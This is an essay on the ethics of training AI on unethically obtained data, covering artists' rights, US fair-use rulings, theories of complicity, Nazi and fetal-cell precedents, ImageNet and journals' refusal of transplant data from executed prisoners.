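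Shoemaker addresses the company's profiting from Davidson's pictures without paying him by comparing copyrights with patents. Anyone who makes an original work automatically gets a copyright, which forbids only certain acts, chiefly copying. A patent lets its owner stop other people from using the invention at all, but it is much harder to get. The invention must be new, useful and not obvious, and only about 56% of the applications that inventors filed in the United States between 1996 and 2005 succeeded. If Davidson could forbid every profitable use of his pictures, he would have the power of a patent without meeting its conditions. Other artists would have the same power over him, and he would need a licence for each work that had inspired him. Shoemaker expects that struggling artists would pay far more in fees than they received, mostly to the dominant sellers of art and media.

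Immanuel Kant gives some support to Davidson's complaint about his style. Kant argued in 1785 that a book is its author's speech and that a pirate publisher forces the author to speak. Shoemaker answers that training does not show Davidson's pictures to any audience. A model is more like the journal of a visitor to the Louvre who writes down the heights, materials and curves of the sculptures, and how these features go together, without copying any sculpture, and then sells the journal to a sculptor.

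The comparison works fairly well for the trained model, leaving aside what the model has memorised, but less well for the corpus. The visitor only looked at the sculptures, whereas a developer downloads a complete copy of each picture and keeps it at least until training ends. Shoemaker treats this copying as an intermediate step that communicates nothing to anyone. The law professor Bracha goes further and argues that a copy made strictly for training does not infringe copyright, because nobody will read or enjoy it. Even if he is right about copyright, the way someone gets a copy can wrong a person, whether or not anyone reads it.

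Shoemaker also considers a right that would forbid only AI training. He calls it ad hoc, because Davidson has no more reason to exclude the machine than to exclude a human artist who learns from him. Legal scholars propose such a right in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* because AI systems can process vast amounts of material. That difference in scale means the right need not be arbitrary. A pedestrian may remember the number plate of a passing car, but most people would want rules for a company that recorded every plate in the city. However, a good reason to create a right now does not show that artists already had it when developers collected their pictures, and without such a right it is hard to say that the collecting wronged them.

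### Keeping out the copying machines

James McIntyre (2026) looks for a restriction that would apply only to machines. In the first of two arguments that Bozenhard describes, he supposes that creators have strong rights like those of a patent holder. When a person learns from a work, that person's freedom of thought usually outweighs the creator's right. A model has no moral status and so no freedom of thought to protect, which means the creator's right would stand. But McIntyre ends up doubting that creators have such strong rights, and Shoemaker gives good reasons to doubt it.

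McIntyre prefers an argument about art galleries. A gallery owner may ban photography and still let people in to look, and a visitor who remembers the paintings in perfect detail has broken no rule. Likewise, a website owner may keep out crawlers that gather training data while admitting people with ordinary browsers. Because the rule applies to a copying device, McIntyre does not have to identify a morally relevant difference between human and machine learning, which he thinks nobody has managed to do. Atkinson (2025) makes a similar legal argument in *In the Mood to Exclude*. He treats a website as personal property, separate from the writing and pictures on it, and wants courts to treat unwelcome scraping as trespass. Courts have tended to dismiss such claims unless the scraper damaged a server.

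Bozenhard objects that this gives the right to the wrong people, because most artists do not own the gallery or website that shows their work. McIntyre replies that artists can bargain with the owners, but Bozenhard thinks only a few famous artists have the power to do so, and the rest need the exposure. Meta trains its models on public posts and photographs from Facebook and Instagram going back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to refuse. Meta both owns the sites and trains on the work, like a gallery owner who takes the photographs in McIntyre's comparison.

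Evidence about how artists protect their work supports this objection. In a survey of 203 professional artists, most of them illustrators and digital artists in North America, 75% wanted to block AI crawlers, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt, the file where a website's owner lists what crawlers may copy (Hingle, 2026). The researchers recruited the artists through online groups, where people who worry about AI may be overrepresented, though that would make the 59% more striking. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) add in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* that a work's rights holder often cannot change that file, and that some crawlers ignore it or pose as crawlers with fewer restrictions. Researchers have also found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in one large dataset of images and text. Hutiri and her colleagues work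 for Sony, which has music and films to protect, but these findings come from other people's studies.

So McIntyre's right protects too few people, but it is still a real right where it applies. If a site's owner has shut out AI crawlers and a developer gets in by disguising one, the developer has deceived the owner, much as Chinese firms allegedly deceived American ones with false accounts.

Bozenhard's own proposal begins with the fact that humans are persons and models are not. People are responsible for how they use others' work. We can praise James Joyce for how he used Homer in *Ulysses* and blame a plagiarist, or a fan fiction writer who adds nothing interesting. Bozenhard calls this "inspirational responsibility". He thinks creative life depends on it, because without it people would care less about attribution, originality and trust. Nobody can sensibly blame a model or ask it to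 justify itself, and he suggests this difference could support restrictions on AI training that don't apply to human artists. He has not yet worked out what property right would follow.

A model cannot answer for what it produces, but the people who choose its training data, type the requests and publish the results may be able to, as a photographer can for a camera's pictures. Bozenhard mentions the developers but worries that responsibility would then spread across too many people. That did not happen in at least one case. The American artist Keith Haring left one of his last paintings unfinished to represent the way AIDS interrupts lives. In late 2023, someone posted a version on social media that generative AI had completed, as Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) recall in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*. Many people were furious, and they had an obvious person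 to blame. The insult would have been much the same if that person had finished the painting by hand.

Taylor and colleagues also interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States. Nine disliked generative AI, four were neutral and two liked it. The artists described making art with and for other people, and many thought that AI companies ignored those relationships. Artists can therefore refuse for reasons that have little to do with money. A developer who knows that an artist has refused has some reason to respect the refusal, even if the artist has no property right to enforce.

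### Fair use in the American courts

A legal scholar warns in *ARTificial*, published in the *Yale Law Journal*, that public debate about generative AI keeps confusing the unethical with the illegal. American judges' reasoning is still useful for the ethical question, because they have had to examine the separate steps of training closely. The lawsuits mostly depend on fair use, which lets people use copyrighted work without permission in some circumstances. Judges consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it.

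In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a group of authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company had bought printed books in bulk and scanned them. It had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them in a central library. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled on the training separately from the stored library, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026). He held that training the models was fair use, and compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well creates competing writers. Scanning the bought books was also fair use. Building a permanent library from pirated copies was not, and Anthropic's later lawful use of some of the books did not excuse it. The company settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026, according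 to Mills's *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (2026).

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors had sued over Meta's language models. Meta had also downloaded books from pirate sites. Unlike Alsup, Chhabria judged the downloading in light of the training it was for, and he found for Meta. He was much more worried than Alsup about competition, reasoning that a model might flood the market with books and so harm authors, even if none of those books resembled theirs. Geddes (2026) notes in *The New Art Forgers* that this reasoning departs from a rule courts have followed since the mid-nineteenth century, under which an infringing work must be "substantially similar" to the original. The thirteen authors lost largely because they had not produced evidence of market harm. Both judges confined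 their rulings to the facts before them.

The US Copyright Office had suggested a month earlier that training might infringe if a model's output would "dilute the market" for similar works. This is a legal version of Goetze's complaint that generators crowd out artists. It has the same weakness as an account of theft, since a model trained on bought books could crowd out authors too. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* argues that the dilution theory is unconstitutional because it treats new books as harmful merely for belonging to the same genre as old ones.

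The US Justice Department took a similar position on 1 September 2026, when it filed a statement in the copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York. It argued that training language models on copyrighted works is generally fair use and that courts should consider any infringing output separately (Sag, 2026, *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*). It also called the dilution theory "deeply flawed" (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*) and stressed the national interest in a strong AI industry. The national interest might justify letting developers use authors' work, but it doesn't affect whether doing so wrongs the authors.

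Four weeks later, on 29 September, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against an AI developer, Ross Intelligence, and for Thomson Reuters. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the ruling as the first American appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write "headnotes", short summaries of the points of law in court opinions. Ross was building a search engine that would answer legal questions with passages from court opinions. It hired a firm to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a question and several good and bad answers, and the writers took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes. The lower court found that they had plainly copied 2,243 headnotes.

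Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used Westlaw's headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's own and hoped to replace Westlaw. Users of Ross's search engine never saw the headnotes, only passages from court opinions, which anyone may copy. So the ruling counts against the idea that copying for training is harmless whenever the public does not see the copies. It may have limited bearing on disputes over chatbots, because Ross's system did not write anything new. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the ruling's scope almost immediately. In early November, Williams (2026) still described the general question as unsettled in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

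### Taking and learning

Alsup's distinction between the library and the training also makes moral sense. If a student steals a chemistry textbook and studies it, she wrongs the bookshop, but she doesn't wrong anyone by knowing chemistry, which she could have learned from a borrowed copy. Likewise, training on a pirated book involves the same calculations as training on a bought one. A writer whose book was pirated can object to how the developer got it, even if no writer can object to what the model learned.

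By this reasoning, pirated books are tainted data. Even if each author lost at most the price of a copy or two, the wrong seems serious enough to count, because a company that could afford the books took millions of them, knowing that they were pirated, from people who live by selling them. It is still much milder than recording prisoners' calls to their families and building a product from them. Pages that a developer copied by disguising its crawler to get past a site's restrictions also seem tainted. Books that a developer bought and scanned are not tainted on any argument considered here, unless Goetze is right that training always requires consent.

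Work that people posted openly, on sites that did not restrict crawlers, is harder to judge. Its makers can fairly say that nobody asked them, but neither Locke's theory nor inspirational responsibility shows that the copying seriously wronged them. Their silence is weak evidence that they agreed, because many artists do not know how to refuse. Developers who collected pictures for the early image generators could perhaps believe that most artists would not mind. After years of protests and lawsuits, developers can no longer believe that, so they have less of an excuse for scraping artists' pictures without asking.

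## Whether using tainted data makes the user complicit

Anthropic itself downloaded the pirated books in its library, so nobody needs a theory of complicity to blame it. Other developers use data that someone else got by wronging people, and they are harder to judge. When the Auschwitz survivors Susan Seiler Vigorito and Eva Kor called any use of Nazi data complicity, they were accusing scientists who had never hurt a prisoner. To be complicit is to share moral responsibility for another person's wrong by contributing to it or endorsing it. The accusation rests on an argument like this:

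1. The data came from a serious wrong.
2. Anyone who uses the data contributes to that wrong or endorses it.
3. Nobody may knowingly contribute to or endorse a serious wrong, unless something more important outweighs it.

If all three premises are true, nobody may knowingly use the data without a very good reason.

Premise 1 is true of tainted data by definition, so people who reject it are disputing whether a particular dataset is tainted. In practice, developers often don't know which parts of a corpus are tainted, but "knowingly" in premise 3 should at least cover those who could easily find out and prefer not to.

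Premise 3 is close to common sense, though its exception matters more for contributing to a wrong than for endorsing it. Few people would blame a locksmith for contributing to a robbery by opening a safe at gunpoint, but it is much harder to imagine what could force him to approve of the robbery. Most of the dispute is therefore about premise 2, the claim that users contribute to the wrong or endorse it.

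### Contributing to a finished act

John Hayward used the Dachau cooling curves some forty years after the experiments, so his work could not have helped to kill the prisoners. The philosopher Dennis Plaisted argues that complicity after the fact "strains the notion of complicity beyond recognition", according to *Against the Use of Knowledge Gained from Animal Experimentation* (2015), a philosophy article comparing animal research with the Nazi data. Plaisted also objects that the charge would condemn too many people. For example, surgeons transplant organs from murder victims, and people don't consider them accomplices to the murders.

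People who consider the user complicit can argue that the user may have encouraged the wrong beforehand or may endorse it afterwards, or that the wrong may still be going on.

Ordering a wrong is the clearest way to contribute to it. Someone who hires a burglar contributes before the burglary and enjoys what he paid for only afterwards. A dealer who always pays cash and never asks questions also contributes, without placing an order, because he gives burglars a reason to steal. By this reasoning OpenAI shares responsibility for whatever was wrong with the labelling work in Kenya, because it commissioned the work. The German air force likewise wanted results from human beings before the Dachau experiments began. The experiments were not done for Canadian fishermen. In all these cases the contribution comes from the order or the dealer's reputation, and later use adds nothing to it. A developer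 has not contributed in this way if it gave no order and the collector had no reason to expect it as a customer, however much it knows when it uses the data.

People can endorse a past wrong without having helped cause it. The theologian James Burtchaell thought that people who benefit from an evil practice associate themselves with it, and that they show this by becoming less able to condemn it. The ethicist Ronald Green felt that merely picking up a book with pictures of people the Nazis had murdered made him an accessory. According to Pozos, some relatives of Dachau prisoners fear that continuing to use the data expresses support for Nazi ideas, though a small number of survivors think using it is permissible.

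Burtchaell's claim is partly a prediction about psychology, and Leo Alexander is a counterexample. He condemned Rascher and recommended Rascher's rewarming method in the same report, which shows that a person can use a result and still detest how someone got it.

Using tainted data is more suspect when the researcher says nothing about how it was obtained. Farahani and Janhonen (2024), in *Indignity of Nazi data*, borrow two kinds of complicity from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas: flattery and failure to denounce. They think that using the Nazi research endorses all of it, including the methods, even if the researcher doesn't mean to, and that a researcher who fails to denounce the methods is complicit in a further way. But the idea of an unintended endorsement is odd. The researcher has really given other people a reason to think he doesn't mind the methods, and he can remove it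 by saying plainly what happened. Most of the scientists who cited the Dachau figures after the war did not say what had happened.

A developer that unknowingly collects one stolen diary among a trillion tokens does not endorse the theft by saying nothing about it. Silence counts more against a firm that knows it trained on prisoners' calls but tells its customers only that it used "conversational speech".

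Some wrongs are still going on when people use the results. *Research, Unethical*, an encyclopedia entry, describes the Tuskegee study, in which American government doctors followed the course of untreated syphilis in Black men in Alabama. They told the men that painful lumbar punctures were treatment, and they withheld real treatment even after the discovery of penicillin. The study ran from 1932 to 1972, and the doctors published findings while it was under way. A doctor who cited those papers with interest in the 1950s helped make the study look worth continuing. A critic who quoted them to expose the study was also using them, but did not help it continue, so using results from an ongoing wrong makes the user complicit only if the use helps the wrong continue.

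Passing tainted data on is sometimes a wrong in itself. Someone who copies a secretly taken photograph of a woman on a beach for a new audience exposes her again, and so wrongs her himself.

### Taking part and making a difference

Collectors often gather data for a market rather than a particular customer, so each customer can say that the data would have existed anyway. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz wrote *Complicity* (2000) largely to answer excuses of this kind. He discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that the city would have burned much the same if any one of them had been absent. Kutz holds that each airman is still accountable for what they did together, because each intended to take part, whatever difference he made.

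The engineers who built the Securus model fit this account, as do the reservists who helped Unit 8200. None of them can excuse themselves by pointing out that a colleague would have done the work. But a student who trains on the Pima table is not taking part in an NIH project, and a developer that buys from the same supplier as its rivals isn't acting together with them. Kutz explains well why the people inside a project are complicit, but he is much less help with outsiders who later use what it produced.

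Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin give more weight to the contribution in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). Their cases include aid workers in camps for Rwandan refugees, where some of the help reached people who had carried out the genocide. On their account, a complicit person knowingly does something that contributes to another's wrong, or at least could have, and need not share the wrongdoer's purpose. How much blame she deserves depends on several things, which they combine in a rough formula:

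blame = (responsibility × badness of the wrong × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility here means how freely a person acted and how well she understood what she was doing. If her contribution is zero, the first product is zero even when the wrong is mass murder. So the horror of Dachau can't, by itself, make a later reader of Alexander's report complicit, while a firm that sets the terms for badly treated labellers can deserve considerable blame for a much smaller wrong. Nobody can measure these quantities. Including shared purpose in the sum is also a little awkward, since on the account's own definition a person who could not have contributed anything isn't complicit.

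### Vaccines and fetal cell lines

Kaveny (2000), in *Appropriation of Evil*, describes the scheme Catholic theologians have used for centuries to grade cooperation with wrongdoing, originally to help priests judge what people confessed. Cooperation is "formal", and never allowed, if the helper intends the wrong, whether for its own sake or as a means to something else. It is "material", and sometimes allowed, if the helper foresees the wrong without intending it. Whether material cooperation is allowed depends on how far the helper's act overlaps with the wrong, how close it is in time, place and causation, whether the wrongdoer needs the help, how bad the wrong is, how bad the consequences of refusing would be, and whether the example will lead other people to do wrong.

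Catholic teaching could be strict about material cooperation, which means helping with a wrong without intending it. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the view that a servant may hold a ladder or open a window for a master on his way to commit rape. Kaveny points out that nothing in the case suggests the servant could have prevented the rape by refusing.

Vaccines are the best-known modern test of the scheme. The makers of the Oxford/AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccine grow the modified virus it contains in the human cell line HEK293, which descends from the kidney tissue of a fetus aborted in the Netherlands in 1972. The Catholic Church regards abortion as a grave wrong, so Catholics considering the vaccine face much the same question as developers with tainted data, whatever the reader thinks about abortion. Giubilini, Minerva and colleagues (2021) trace the Vatican's answer in *The ‘Ethical’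 COVID-19 Vaccine is the One that Preserves Lives*.

The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, judged in a document published in English in 2006 that people who use vaccines made with cells derived from an aborted fetus cooperate in the abortion only very mildly. A woman who takes such a vaccine does not intend the abortion, so her cooperation is not formal. It is "mediate", or indirect, because she played no direct part in the abortion, "remote" because the abortion happened about fifty years ago, and "passive" because she could have done nothing to prevent it. The Academy held that the makers and distributors were complicit too, in different ways and degrees. It asked Catholics to avoid such vaccines when they safely could and to ask for alternatives, but allowed them to use the vaccines for the time being if children or the public would otherwise be in considerable danger.

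In 2017 the Academy went further, saying that people who use these vaccines today do not cooperate with abortion in any morally relevant way. It also stressed the duty to protect others by vaccination. In 2020 the Vatican's doctrinal office permitted Covid-19 vaccines linked to abortion where people had no suitable alternative. Some American bishops still pressed the US government to favour research that did not use cells derived from aborted fetuses.

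The Academy's later view seems better. A taxi driver who takes a customer to a brothel is a little remote from what happens there, but his driving helps to bring it about. A woman vaccinated in 2021 contributed nothing to an abortion in 1972, so it is misleading to call her involvement "remote". Giubilini and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that the abortion was wrong, and still conclude that a causal link to it does not make present research unethical. They think the research is a duty if it will save lives.

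Jones (2022), in *Religious Concerns About COVID-19 Vaccines*, adds that nobody had the abortions in order to produce vaccines. The cells, now thousands of generations away from the original, keep growing in the laboratory, so manufacturers need no more fetal tissue. These facts weaken the comparison with AI. Unit 8200 wanted the conversations of Palestinians who were under no suspicion because those conversations were useful for training. Developers also keep collecting more data, because a language corpus goes out of date in a way that a cell line does not.

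The cell line's history may include a second wrong, one that more closely matches the case of unethically obtained data. Nobody performed the abortion to obtain cells, just as the Germans did not starve the Warsaw Ghetto to obtain measurements. But Giubilini and colleagues mention that it was not uncommon at the time for researchers to use tissue from abortions without the woman's consent. If that happened here, taking the tissue wronged her. So a person who sees nothing wrong with abortion could still have a reason to call the cells tainted, and one who condemns it would need to consider consent as well.

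### Kaveny on appropriating the fruits of evil

Kaveny thinks theologians have been wrong to treat cases like these as questions of cooperation, which are about whether someone may help a wrongdoer. A scientist who wants to use the Nazi data is helping nobody do wrong, but wants to know whether he may use what the wrongdoer produced. Kaveny calls this "appropriation" of evil. One of her examples is a worker who gets a promotion only because her employer unjustly fired a colleague. Accepting the job doesn't help the employer fire him, but it may still trouble her.

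The worst kind of appropriation, which Kaveny calls ratification, corresponds to formal cooperation. Neo-Nazi scientists who used the Dachau data would be adopting the experiments as their own, and she compares this to "using someone else to do the dirty work". Other users face the lesser dangers of "seepage", in which people gradually come to see the wrong more favourably because it is useful to them, and self-deception about their own motives.

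She finds even anti-Nazi scientists' use of the data "extremely difficult to justify". The Nazis ran the experiments to get these data, and later scientists want them for much the same immediate purpose, to learn about the human body. Fetal tissue from abortions worries her less in these respects, because it is an unwanted by-product and researchers can get some of it in other ways. But abortions are continuing, and researchers who depend on a steady supply of tissue may become reluctant to oppose them.

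Plaisted replies that harm to other people is more troubling than damage to the user's character. That is a fair answer in Hayward's case, since his attitude to Rascher could not affect any prisoner. It is weaker when the data is still being collected. A company whose product depends on recorded prison calls has a financial reason to oppose any rule that would let prisoners refuse, so seepage inside the company can hurt the prisoners.

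Appropriation without ratification neither contributes to a wrong nor endorses it, so it is not complicity in the sense used here, though people who gain from a wrong without contributing to it may still owe something. Farahani and Janhonen blur this difference when they say that a researcher who knowingly chooses Nazi data is probably engaged in active material cooperation with the experiments, while a patient who later benefits is not. The researcher is not cooperating with anyone, though it is reasonable to expect more of him than of the patient, because he knew where the data came from and could have chosen not to use them.

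Kaveny deliberately leaves out the good that the data might do, but Freedman (1992), in *Moral Analysis and the Use of Nazi Experimental Results*, starts with it. He thinks philosophers aren't competent to judge whether the results are valid or what generalisations from them are worth, and that the moral analysis can begin only when others have settled these questions. This is sensible for the Dachau data, because if the figures are worthless, there is no benefit to weigh against the wrong. But the experts may never settle the matter. Andrew Ivy, the American physiologist who evaluated the experiments for the Nuremberg trials, wrote that they had no real scientific value, but by 1954 he was telling a heart specialist that the cooling studies had "some very worthwhile results".

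Freedman's order can also be the wrong way round when the data is for sale. A developer that buys worthless recordings has still paid somebody to make them, so its contribution to the wrongdoing doesn't depend on their quality.

### A dead man's records and a paid supplier

Suppose a medical AI developer trains a model on measurements from the papers of a doctor who experimented on prisoners and died decades ago. The developer found the papers in a public archive, the prison has closed, and nobody is paid for them. Another developer buys similar measurements from a company that is experimenting on prisoners now and will continue next month. The two sets of data are equally accurate and useful.

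The developer with the archive papers has contributed nothing to the experiments, since the doctor did not work for it and nobody is left to continue them. It could still endorse them, for example by praising the doctor as a bold pioneer, but it can avoid that by describing honestly what he did. Kaveny would warn the developer to watch its own attitude, especially once the model starts to earn money. If using the papers is wrong, the main reason must be something other than complicity, such as disrespect for the prisoners.

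The developer that pays the company is complicit because, in Kaveny's terms, it can intend what the company does, not just predict it. The owners of a tourist shop near Old Faithful, the geyser in Yellowstone, rely on its eruptions but can't intend them, because nothing they do affects the geyser. An undertaker who opened an office near Al Capone's headquarters in Chicago would be relying on murders in the same way. A buyer's money, however, affects what the seller does. Kaveny says that researchers who signed a contract with an abortion provider for a certain number of fetal remains a year might well intend at least that many abortions. By the same reasoning, a developer that signed a contract for 10,000 new measurements from prisoners might well intend that they be taken.

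If the developer buys only a finished batch and promises nothing, it need not intend any further experiments. But it can foresee them and is helping to pay for them, which makes its cooperation material, and only a very serious reason could excuse it. Saying that a rival would have bought the batch does little to excuse the developer, because the servant with the ladder could have said that his master would get in anyway.

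Pozos imagines a harder case, in which a dictatorship tests nerve agent antidotes on condemned prisoners. An American military doctor receives a copy of the secret report, which records 20 deaths and looks reliable. The experiments may be continuing, but the doctor has paid nobody, and if the regime doesn't know she has the report, she can use the findings without contributing to the experiments. That would change if she offered the regime's scientists money, or an invitation to a conference, for the next report. Pozos leaves open what she should do with the report she has.

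### The blood diamond argument

Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, applied a similar idea to AI. They examined a subset of ImageNet, about 1.2 million photographs that researchers have used to train many models. They confirmed 62 that were pornographic, exposed people's private parts, or had been taken up women's skirts or covertly on beaches. Roughly 83,000 pictures showed people, and the compilers had asked none of those people for permission. Using a face-search website, Prabhu and Birhane easily found the real names of some of the women in the voyeuristic pictures, who included teachers, medical professionals and professors.

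"Large image datasets: A pyrrhic win for computer vision?" compares models trained on a tainted dataset to jewellery made with blood diamonds, which armed groups sell to pay for wars, and to carvings made from poached ivory. It argues that the moral burden passes to every application of the model, even one that looks harmless, such as art made with the image generators BigGAN and Artbreeder.

Someone who buys a blood diamond is complicit, even though the stone is already out of the ground, because the money goes back through several dealers to people who will use it to fight and to mine more diamonds. ImageNet's compilers, by contrast, offered it free to researchers, and the man who photographed strangers on a beach did not work for them and earned nothing from BigGAN. An artist who uses Artbreeder is therefore more like the developer with the dead doctor's papers than like the diamond buyer.

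Another difficulty is that a model learns a little from each of a million pictures, whereas a particular diamond either came from a war zone or did not. The 62 worst pictures are about one in 19,000, and a model trained without them would probably work just as well. If every picture of a person who never consented counts, the share rises to 6 or 7%, but the typical wrong is much less serious. Prabhu and Birhane don't explain how the burden passes from picture to dataset to model to artwork, or whether it shrinks along the way. If it never shrinks, their argument is open to Plaisted's objection about organs from murder victims.

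Prabhu and Birhane's case is stronger against the ImageNet dataset itself. While the pictures circulate, anyone can use a face-search site to identify the women in them, so a university that hosts a copy is adding to an ongoing wrong. The curators of a different collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, withdrew it after news coverage of an early version of Prabhu and Birhane's paper. The two also argue that ImageNet's success taught the field to treat strangers' photographs as free raw material, but that argument concerns encouraging later collectors.

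### From the collector to the ordinary user

"Complicit" is too weak a word for a collector who coerces or deceives people, because the collector is the wrongdoer. Securus and Unit 8200 collected the data and built their own models, so the charge of complicity applies mainly to the people and contractors who helped them. The operator of a web crawler is harder to classify. An operator that copies a stolen diary someone else posted did not steal it, but may expose the diarist again by publishing the crawl.

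Whether a model developer is complicit in a separate collector's wrongdoing depends mostly on its dealings with that collector. It is complicit if it orders the collection, lets collectors know that it will take whatever they bring, or pays for data while the wrong continues. Downloading an old dataset from a free archive involves none of these, although the developer may still be at fault for copying material that exposes people.

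A bank that puts a chatbot on its website does not handle the training data. Some of its fee may pay for more data, so it contributes a little, and even less if the developer would have bought the data anyway. A prison that uses Securus to monitor calls is much more involved, because it supplies the calls and may be able to insist that the company not train on them. ICE would be even more involved if its voice-profile plan goes ahead, because it would own the recordings and order the system.

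Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe usually doesn't know what data the model was trained on and has no practical way to find out. Kaveny treats buying a cheap dress, with reason to believe that the manufacturer exploited poor children to make it, as another case of appropriation. In a later magazine article, she argued that the old idea of cooperation could not deal with such shoppers and called for new thinking about "systemic structures of complicity". *Cooperation with Evil Reconsidered* tolerates some material cooperation, as the older theologians did, but includes a duty to take concrete steps to reduce the suffering involved.

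That is close to the Vatican's 2006 advice to use the vaccine if necessary and ask for a better one. A chatbot user can ask the developer where its data came from, though one customer's email will probably achieve very little. A hospital about to buy access for thousands of staff can refuse to sign until it gets an answer, so it has much less excuse for not asking.

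## Whether refusing tainted data deters further wrongs

A hospital may have reason to refuse a model trained on tainted data even if buying it would not make the hospital complicit. If buyers generally refused such models, companies would have less to gain by coercing or deceiving people to get data. Such refusals would protect people from future wrongs, so they could be right even where using the data would do some good.

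### The argument for a general refusal

Suppose a doctor can save a patient with a finding that a colleague obtained by abusing prisoners who have since died. Using it looks right, because it saves a life and refusing would help none of the prisoners. Rule utilitarians, who judge general practices by their results instead of judging each act separately, would also ask what other researchers learn from this. If doctors always use such findings, an ambitious researcher can expect colleagues to adopt whatever he discovers, however he discovers it, which gives him a reason to abuse more prisoners. If the practice leads to more deaths than it prevents, doctors should refuse all such findings, including the one that would have saved this patient. Farahani and Janhonen report an argument of this kind, that using Nazi data may teach future scientists that they can bargain with malevolence.

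Governments that refuse to pay ransoms reason in much the same way. They expect refusal to lead to fewer kidnappings, and they accept that a hostage may die as a result. But they are risking the life of someone already in danger for a benefit to future victims that is only predicted. If refusing doesn't change what kidnappers or researchers do, someone may die without any future victim being spared.

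Exceptions could weaken the deterrent. Farahani and Janhonen would still let researchers use Nazi data against life-threatening diseases. A collector whose data could save lives would then know that people will eventually use them, and such data may be the most worth committing a crime for. One remedy is to allow the use but withhold credit by not naming the collector, which Arthur Caplan proposed for the Nazi scientists in 1988. That could deter a researcher who wants fame, but not one who wants to sell the data or use them himself.

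### Whether wrongdoers care about later users

Refusing to use tainted data can deter only people who want something the refusal takes away, such as a scientific reputation, and people seldom commit atrocities to gain one. Refusal would not have deterred the German air force, which wanted data from the Dachau freezing experiments to help save its airmen, whether or not anyone else ever used the data. It might have had more effect on some of the individuals involved. Ernst Holzlöhner presented the results to colleagues at a conference, and Sigmund Rascher hoped the work would qualify him for a university post.

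The philosopher Godlovitch (1997), in *Forbidding Nasty Knowledge*, grants that the utilitarian case for using ill-gotten knowledge is strong, and he finds it morally questionable to forbid its use where we know it can help. Yet he thinks some qualms remain, and he rejects several arguments meant to remove them. He also notes that people regularly benefit from great evils of the distant past without any qualms. He explains this inconsistency, without quite defending it, by a "principle of decent delay", which lets people ignore a benefit's origins after enough time has passed. The principle rests on our natural forgetfulness, which he thinks frees us to attend to newer and closer evils.

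Deterrence would be a better reason than forgetfulness for treating old tainted data differently from recent data. Refusing a recent finding may affect people who are still collecting, while refusing a very old one probably affects nobody. But if developers announced that they would accept any data after ten years, collectors could wait and still benefit, although a recording of everyday speech would lose some of its value in that time.

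### Journals and the organs of executed prisoners

Medical journals are a good place to look for evidence of deterrence because they have had a rule of refusal for decades. The current version, in the World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), is that reports of research that breaks the declaration's principles "should not be accepted for publication". The association adopted a similar sentence in 1975. The rule applies to editors' decisions about what to publish and does not tell doctors to ignore results already in print.

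China's transplant system has been a test of whether refusing tainted data deters further wrongs. Over 90% of the organs transplanted in China before 2010 came from prisoners, according to *Human rights violations in organ procurement practice in China*. Officials denied the practice for years and first admitted it in late 2005. In 2012 Caplan and two editors of the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, Rockman and Turka, announced that the journal would immediately stop considering papers on human organ transplants unless the authors could substantiate the donor's uncoerced consent. Several transplant journals also refuse data derived from executed prisoners.

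In 2019 the Australian bioethicist Wendy Rogers and her colleagues reviewed 445 studies of 85,477 transplants in China, all published in English-language journals. In 412 studies, the authors did not say whether the organs came from executed prisoners, and in 439 they did not report that the donors had consented. Yet 324 reported approval by an ethics committee. Nineteen papers whose authors claimed to have used no prisoners' organs included 2,688 transplants from before 2010, when China had no volunteer donor programme. Editors already had a rule against publishing research that used executed prisoners' organs, but most had evidently not asked where the organs came from.

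Rogers called for retractions, and by October 2025 journals had retracted 44 of the 445 papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Despite new retractions, suspect organ transplant papers remain in the literature*. Rogers thought a recent rise in retractions might be due to a campaign volunteer who had emailed all the journals. Retraction often comes very late. In July 2026, *Transplant International* retracted a 2015 paper on liver transplants that surgeons at a hospital in Guangzhou had carried out between 2006 and 2010. According to *Retraction* (2026), the authors had ignored repeated requests to say who the donors were. Authors at the same hospital had earlier told *PLOS ONE* that most of the hospital's organs from 2004 to 2008 came from executed prisoners, and the journal retracted their paper too (*Retraction* (2019)). Retracting a paper ten years after it helped a surgeon's career is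 a weak penalty.

The clearest measured change is in the journals' own rules. Bramstedt and Xu (2019), in *A 10-year follow up of publishing ethics in China*, compared the instructions that 11 Chinese journals gave to authors in 2008 and 2018. The number requiring ethics approval and informed consent rose from two to ten. None excluded data from unethical organ donation, although Bramstedt and Xu had asked for such a rule ten years earlier. They did not check whether the journals enforced the new requirements and had no comparison group to show what caused the change.

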